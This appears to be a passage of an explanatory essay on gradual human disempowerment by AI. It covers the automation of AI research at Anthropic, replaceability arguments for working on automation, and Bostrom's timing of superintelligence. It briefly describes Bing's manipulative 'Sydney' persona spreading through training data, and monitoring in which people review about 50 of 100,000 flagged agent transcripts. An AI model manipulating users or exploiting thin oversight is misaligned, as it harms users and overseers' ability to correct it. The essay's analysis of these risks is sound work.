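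Suppose a government spends £10 billion on schools, which eventually raises wages by £40 billion. If it taxes wages at 30%, it gets £12 billion back, so even leaders who don't care about children have a reason to pay for schools. Now suppose AI does most jobs and the same schools raise wages by only £8 billion. The government gets back £2.4 billion, a loss of £7.6 billion. It will keep the schools open only if voters insist or its leaders value education for its own sake.

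About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies earn most of their money by making what working people want. If AI replaces workers, they will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to serve them. States also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens to "rentier states", which live on revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to the public.

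Culture depends on people because ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts this point. AI could remove that limit by spreading ideas itself. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

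Pressure in one area can spread to the others. A company that saves money by automating can spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation, as tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. Governments that insist on human officials may fall behind those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the second outcome as a chain of events in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses, which leave people unable to meet their basic needs.

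### Wages could rise before they collapse

Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. To see how this could happen, suppose a product requires ten tasks, each of which takes a person an hour, and a town has 100 workers. Machines take over one task after another, but the town has only enough energy to make 40 products an hour.

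| Tasks left for people | Products per hour | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 |

Automation makes each worker more valuable until only three tasks are left for people, because the same 100 people produce more, eventually over three times as much as before. With two tasks left, the town needs only 80 of them, and the other 20 will accept lower pay to get work. Wages can therefore fall sharply while people still do a fifth of the tasks.

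Workers would have the most bargaining power just before the fall, when they would be doing well and have little reason to use it. New tasks for people would postpone the fall, and the town might never automate the last few tasks. But if the example is roughly right, rising wages are poor evidence that people will keep their influence.

### Owners, voters and loyal machines

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if they still owned the machines, citing an example from Beren Millidge. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with great wealth and political power, but lost influence to entrepreneurs because most of the new wealth came from industry. Suppose a family owns 1% of a country's wealth and its property grows by 5% a year, while the country's total wealth grows by 20%. After twenty years, the family is about 2.7 times as rich, but its share has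 fallen to 0.07%.

If the family had owned part of every company and reinvested its returns, its share would have stayed at 1%. So ownership can protect people who hold a broad share of the AI economy, but many people own little or nothing. The landowners lost power to other people, under laws that still protected their property, so their decline is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines made most of the decisions.

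Voters might keep their power too. Pensioners do little paid work and receive a lot of public money, yet governments are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote. So explicit control can last for decades after people stop being economically useful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone depended on the state.

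That is also the main difficulty with taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution only moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who lose their economic power then rely entirely on the state, just as the state stops relying on their taxes. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has remained a democracy since it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, but it was already a stable one, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Its experience suggests that a country should secure its citizens' rights before the new revenue arrives.

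AI systems might also act loyally for their users, as good lawyers do for their clients. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects people to lose power even then, because they will voluntarily hand over more and more of it. If a manager checks every decision and her rival doesn't, she may lose customers, and a loyal AI would tell her so. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people already handed consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations. People can delegate and still keep control, as a patient who trusts her surgeon can still refuse the operation, but they lose control when refusing would hurt them too much.

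Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole scenario as technological determinism. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. For example, people who lose their jobs can organise, and politicians may want their votes. He also points out that expectations themselves have effects, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI might cause before the technology arrives.

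This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or certain. But Kulveit and colleagues do expect some people to resist, and argue that competitors who don't resist will displace them. Jedlička identifies ways society could push back, but not how strongly it would. The wage example suggests that timing matters too, because the same protest would achieve much more with three tasks left than with one.

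### AI that develops AI

Replacing people in AI research would do the most to make technology autonomous, because that work determines what the next models can do. Anthropic has published more about this than most companies. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on the company's stock market filing. From July to September, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

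But 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much research. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, examined an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merged per day. He found that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Anthropic has a broader measure of AI's role in its research, described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February,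 but did none of the work fully autonomously.

In *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Huamani (2026) reports that "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on about 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of it under close human direction. Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness, because the rater could share the blind spots of the model it is rating. Outsiders could test this by rating a sample of the same tasks.

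Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical Claude Code session, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The study covered about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, including sessions by outside users. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude had not yet shown the "research taste" to choose which problems matter most.

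That could change. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude chose a better next step than a human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the experiment used moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn, when it was unusually easy to do better. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of six leading models did real tasks from Epoch's work to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

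Supervision has also become largely automatic. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and that people review about 50 of them. If reading a transcript took half an hour, reading all 100,000 would require 1,250 full-time employees. People still decide what the monitors look for, but they see very little of what the agents do.

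METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

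A faster pace weakens human control even if people make every important decision. If progress has doubled in speed, a parliament that takes two years to pass a law faces four years' worth of change at the old rate. Secrecy also makes control harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

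In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold gives people little control if they can't tell when a model has crossed it.

None of this makes AI research autonomous yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures to change if labs coordinate to slow down. Such a change would be impossible if AI's share of the work grew regardless of what people chose.

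### Could people get better at steering?

Kulveit thinks human control could also strengthen. In a reply to Barnett and colleagues, he objected that they ignore the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting as a group. He says humanity is not very coordinated now, but a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose its own path of technological development. He describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless.

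One critic answered that such a change might take centuries, whereas the problem could arrive within decades, and asked what the coordination tools would be. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf and better tools for forecasting a policy's effects. For example, 50 companies might all benefit if each trained junior staff, but any company that did so alone would lose its trainees to the others. Each could authorise an AI delegate to sign a pledge that takes effect only if all 50 sign, so no company would risk being the only one to pay for training. The delegates might agree on terms in an afternoon, but the companies would still need a way to punish anyone who broke the pledge.

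AI can also help people who don't want coordination, for instance by writing better propaganda or finding loopholes in a treaty. Businesses will probably pay more for automation than for coordination tools, because an employer keeps much of what automation saves, while the benefits of a good agreement are spread among everyone. Governments and charities may therefore have to fund coordination tools if these are to be ready in time.

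About two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett described a future in which people retire, hand power to AI and lose control as its values drift. He called this outcome very bad, but suggested that people could use AI to foresee it and work out how to prevent it. In his reply to Kulveit, he said he had worded this poorly. He objects to AI taking power by force, but thinks a voluntary transfer would probably be good, or at least morally neutral.

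It is often hard to tell whether people hand control to AI voluntarily. A manager who lets AI make decisions because her company would otherwise go bankrupt chooses to do so, but she has no acceptable alternative.

### How to tell which trend is winning

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the complexity of new laws. These are useful measures of how much people delegate, but the first two could rise whether or not people are losing control. Better evidence would come from what happens when people try to change something:

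| Test | If control is weakening | If people are getting better at steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hide known errors in work that people approve | Reviewers catch fewer each year | Reviewers catch as many or more |
| Withdraw an AI system | The work stops, so people soon restore it | People carry on or switch to another system |
| Compare public spending with what voters want as wages shrink | The gap grows | The gap stays the same or narrows |
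| Follow agreements between rival companies or countries | Few include checks, and most collapse | More include checks, and they last |

Suppose an AI writes a hospital's prescriptions, and the hospital secretly adds 100 wrong ones a year to those its doctors review. If the doctors catch 90 in the first year and 40 in the third, they have lost much of their control, even though a doctor still signs every prescription. Without the planted errors, the hospital might miss this decline, because doctors also catch fewer mistakes when a better AI makes fewer.

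When the American government had two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, customers could use other models in the meantime. Withdrawing the software that runs a country's tax offices would be much harder. A government could find out how much harder by switching the software off for one day a year, as hospitals test their backup generators, and recording how much of the work its staff could still do.

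## If full automation is coming anyway, does it matter who hastens it?

If a country switched off its tax software to test how much it depended on AI, it would need time to act on what it learned. Barnett and colleagues want to shorten that time because they think full automation is certain and desirable. Someone could agree that it is certain but doubt that its certainty gives anyone permission or a reason to speed it up.

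People who work on full automation usually think it is permissible because someone else would do the work if they refused. Their reason for doing it is that sooner is better. These arguments conflict, because the first assumes that an engineer can't change when automation arrives and the second assumes that she can. If she can't, she may escape blame for hastening it, but she can't claim credit either. If she can, the credit could be large. About 170,000 people die every day, so by bringing forward the end of disease and ageing by one day, she could claim to have saved roughly that many lives. But she would also share responsibility for any harm that comes from having a day less to prepare.

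### If I don't, someone else will

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) gives the philosophical version of this argument. If a charity's doctor saves ten lives a week and the next-best candidate would have saved nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week, not ten. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. An altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company probably causes no more pollution than whoever would have had her job, and she can give away much of her salary.

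MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing. One of his examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. An engineer who joins Mechanize to hasten automation does the opposite, and the company presumably hired her because it expected her to do the work better than the next candidate.

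Sometimes the replacement would be worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who is offered a job making chemical weapons and knows that a more zealous person will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. AI safety researchers at frontier companies face a similar choice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged them to leave. But if less careful people would take their places, that is a reason to stay.

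Replacement is also rarely complete. If someone turns down a job, the employer may leave the post empty or hire someone much less capable. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once partly defended taking harmful jobs on the grounds that someone else would do them anyway. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), its co-founder Benjamin Todd apologised for having sometimes presented this argument too simply. He wrote that taking a very harmful job still adds a lot of harm, even if half the harm would have happened anyway.

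In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn makes a similar point using supply and demand. One more willing worker lowers wages slightly, so firms hire more people and some existing workers leave. If a 1% fall in wages makes firms hire 2% more people and 0.5% of workers leave, each newcomer adds 0.8 of a job (2/2.5). If firms instead hire 0.5% more people and 2% of workers leave, each newcomer adds 0.2. Todd gave the same range in a comment on Kuhn's post. Kuhn adds that some firms hire everyone who is good enough, so a newcomer there displaces nobody. Paul Christiano replied that such firms would raise their standards as their field filled up, so the effect would still be closer to the supply-and-demand figure.

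Leading AI researchers are probably near the top of that range. Drago cites a reported $1 billion offer from Meta to one researcher, which the company had to raise by half before he accepted. A company wouldn't pay that much for someone who was easy to replace. Todd (2012) also points out, in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, that each replacement sets off a chain of others, because displaced candidates take other jobs. If the engineer Mechanize would otherwise have hired joins another AI company, the industry has still gained a worker.

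Governments and companies use the argument too. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair as saying in 2002 that if Britain stopped selling arms, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". But a new AI lab puts pressure on the others rather than simply taking another's place, so it can make the race more dangerous even if it never wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the teams are bitter rivals and nobody knows anyone's capability, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

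Suppose, though, that someone really is replaceable. Five soldiers in a firing squad can each say that the prisoner would have died even without their shot. If that cleared them, nobody would be responsible for the death. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) argues that people take part in someone else's wrong only by contributing to it causally. But each soldier's bullet can contribute to the death even though the other four would have been enough. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) found that people hold someone more responsible the harder it would have been to replace them.

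### The same destination by different routes

Keller draws a comparison with the end of British rule. The United States, Canada and India all became independent, but how they did so still affects them today. Keller notes that India has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and that the United States protects free speech unusually strongly because Americans made it a priority in the 1780s.

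The longer the effects of full automation last, the more it matters how the transition happens compared with when. If a rushed transition left society permanently 5% worse off than a careful one, the loss over 200 years would equal the loss from a ten-year delay (5% of 200 is 10).

Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, has given a reason to care how full automation arrives. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government payments or charity. But Barnett also warned that advanced AI might be bad for people if they lost their wealth through expropriation or revolution. How people fare therefore depends partly on whether reliable protections exist before wages fall.

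The Amish are a human example of Keller's point about water that stays above the sea. They still live apart from much of modern technology, despite strong incentives to adopt it. Keller concedes that stronger neighbours would have conquered such a society in feudal times. The Amish are safe because a powerful country protects them, so their example is more encouraging for communities than for whole nations.

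### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Some people will die if better technology is delayed. Keller, who doesn't want the United States to stop AI progress on its own, worries about children who will die waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8 billion. Suppose a year's delay caused all 60 million deaths. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save as many lives on average as it took if it lowered the risk that AI kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million.

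The figure depends on several assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| Ordinary medicine and narrow AI prevent a quarter of the deaths anyway | 0.56 points |
| AI without the delay has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.38 points |
| AI cures diseases but not ageing, so those it saves gain 10 years each, while the average person has 40 to lose | 0.19 points |
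| 80 billion future people count as well | 0.07 points |
| Waiting adds 0.2 points of risk from other causes, such as war | 0.95 points |
| The disaster would kill half of humanity | 1.5 points |

The 50% case needs a smaller reduction because the people who die during the delay would have lived only if AI had turned out to be safe, which halves the benefit of hurrying. If success gave everyone centuries of extra life, the basic figure would hardly change, because people killed by the delay and people killed by the disaster would both lose those centuries.

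Whether a year is likely to achieve the reduction depends mostly on how dangerous AI is to begin with. A year would have to remove about three-quarters of a 1% risk, but only 7% of a 10% risk and less than 1% of a 50% risk.

Many experts put the risk high enough that delay would easily be worthwhile. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if development goes as fast as it can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Neither figure is exactly the chance that everyone dies, since people could lose power and survive. Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would help, and it would help very little if labs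 spent that year making their models more capable.

### Bostrom's case for speed

Barnett and colleagues predict cures and abundance but don't weigh them against the risk of disaster. Bostrom (2026) weighs such benefits against that risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of other causes.

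In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they have 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But the model compares launching now only with never launching. At a risk of 90%, launching now gives people 140 years on average. If a year's work cut the risk to 80%, waiting that year would give them nearly twice as many.

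In Bostrom's later models, which allow for waiting, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the risk starts low, and typically best to wait a few years if it starts higher. Very slow progress on safety also favours an early launch, because waiting then achieves little. Caring less about the distant future tends to lengthen the best delay, unless life after superintelligence is much better than life now. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, since researchers can learn most about safety once they can study the real system.

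Bostrom's basic timing model makes some of these waits too short because it assumes that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year. That rate fits an average of 40 years left to live, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year roughly breaks even at Bostrom's death rate, but at the real rate it is worthwhile to keep waiting until the risk falls to about 7%. That takes around ten years, or somewhat less because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they age.

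Bostrom is right that an average hides conflicts of interest. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours speed. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in capability when it ended. But he counts only the interests of people alive today, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. In *full speed ahead*, his reply to Bostrom, Olle Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he might be expected to gain from speed.

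Bostrom gives good reasons not to delay forever, but much weaker reasons to hurry all the way to full automation. His preferred pause would also require developers to hold back a finished system, which they are less likely to do if they believe stopping is futile.

### Can believing it make it true?

Belief in inevitability matters most when each competitor would be careful if it expected the others to be. In the earlier example of two labs, if the fine for racing is 20, a lab should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 12 chance that its rival will be. If the fine is 10, the chance must be at least 11 in 12. A lab that thinks racing is inevitable puts the chance near zero, so it races in both cases. If its rival thinks the same, both race and their prediction comes true, even though a fine of 20 could have kept them from racing if they had been slightly more hopeful about each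 other.

Beliefs also affect which technologies get money and talent. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, funded by donors who expected no financial return, and argues that choices like this advanced AI well before it was profitable. If Mechanize persuades engineers that tools for workers have no future, fewer of them will build such tools, and the tools will be worse.

This effect has limits. In the two-lab example, beliefs don't matter if there is no fine or if the fine is large enough. If agents were ten times cheaper than assisted workers, pessimism about tools would hardly be needed to explain why the tools lost. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, as when Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons encouraged efforts to stop it.

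### A convenient belief

Drago calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He says technocalvinism leaves people feeling blameless for what they build, and he compares blaming incentives to saying "I was just following orders". Keller similarly objects to people presenting themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

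But a belief can be both convenient and true. A surgeon who is paid for each operation may be right that a patient needs one. A financial or emotional interest is a reason to check the evidence more carefully. Bengio, for example, admits that for years he played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved.

It helps to check whether people without the same interest reach the same conclusion. Alexander does this when he answers the accusation that AI companies warn about extinction to promote their products, pointing out that independent experts are just as worried. The claim of inevitability partly passes the same check. Heilbroner and Kelly defended versions of it, and Branwen argued that agents would beat tools, though none of them had an automation company to staff. Drago's charge therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but his historical examples may weaken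 it.

The charge also applies less to Barnett and colleagues than to some of the people they hope to recruit. The founders think full automation will be good, so they don't need inevitability as an excuse. But inevitability isn't enough to excuse an engineer who expects full automation to do great harm. As 80,000 Hours points out, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot that person anyway.
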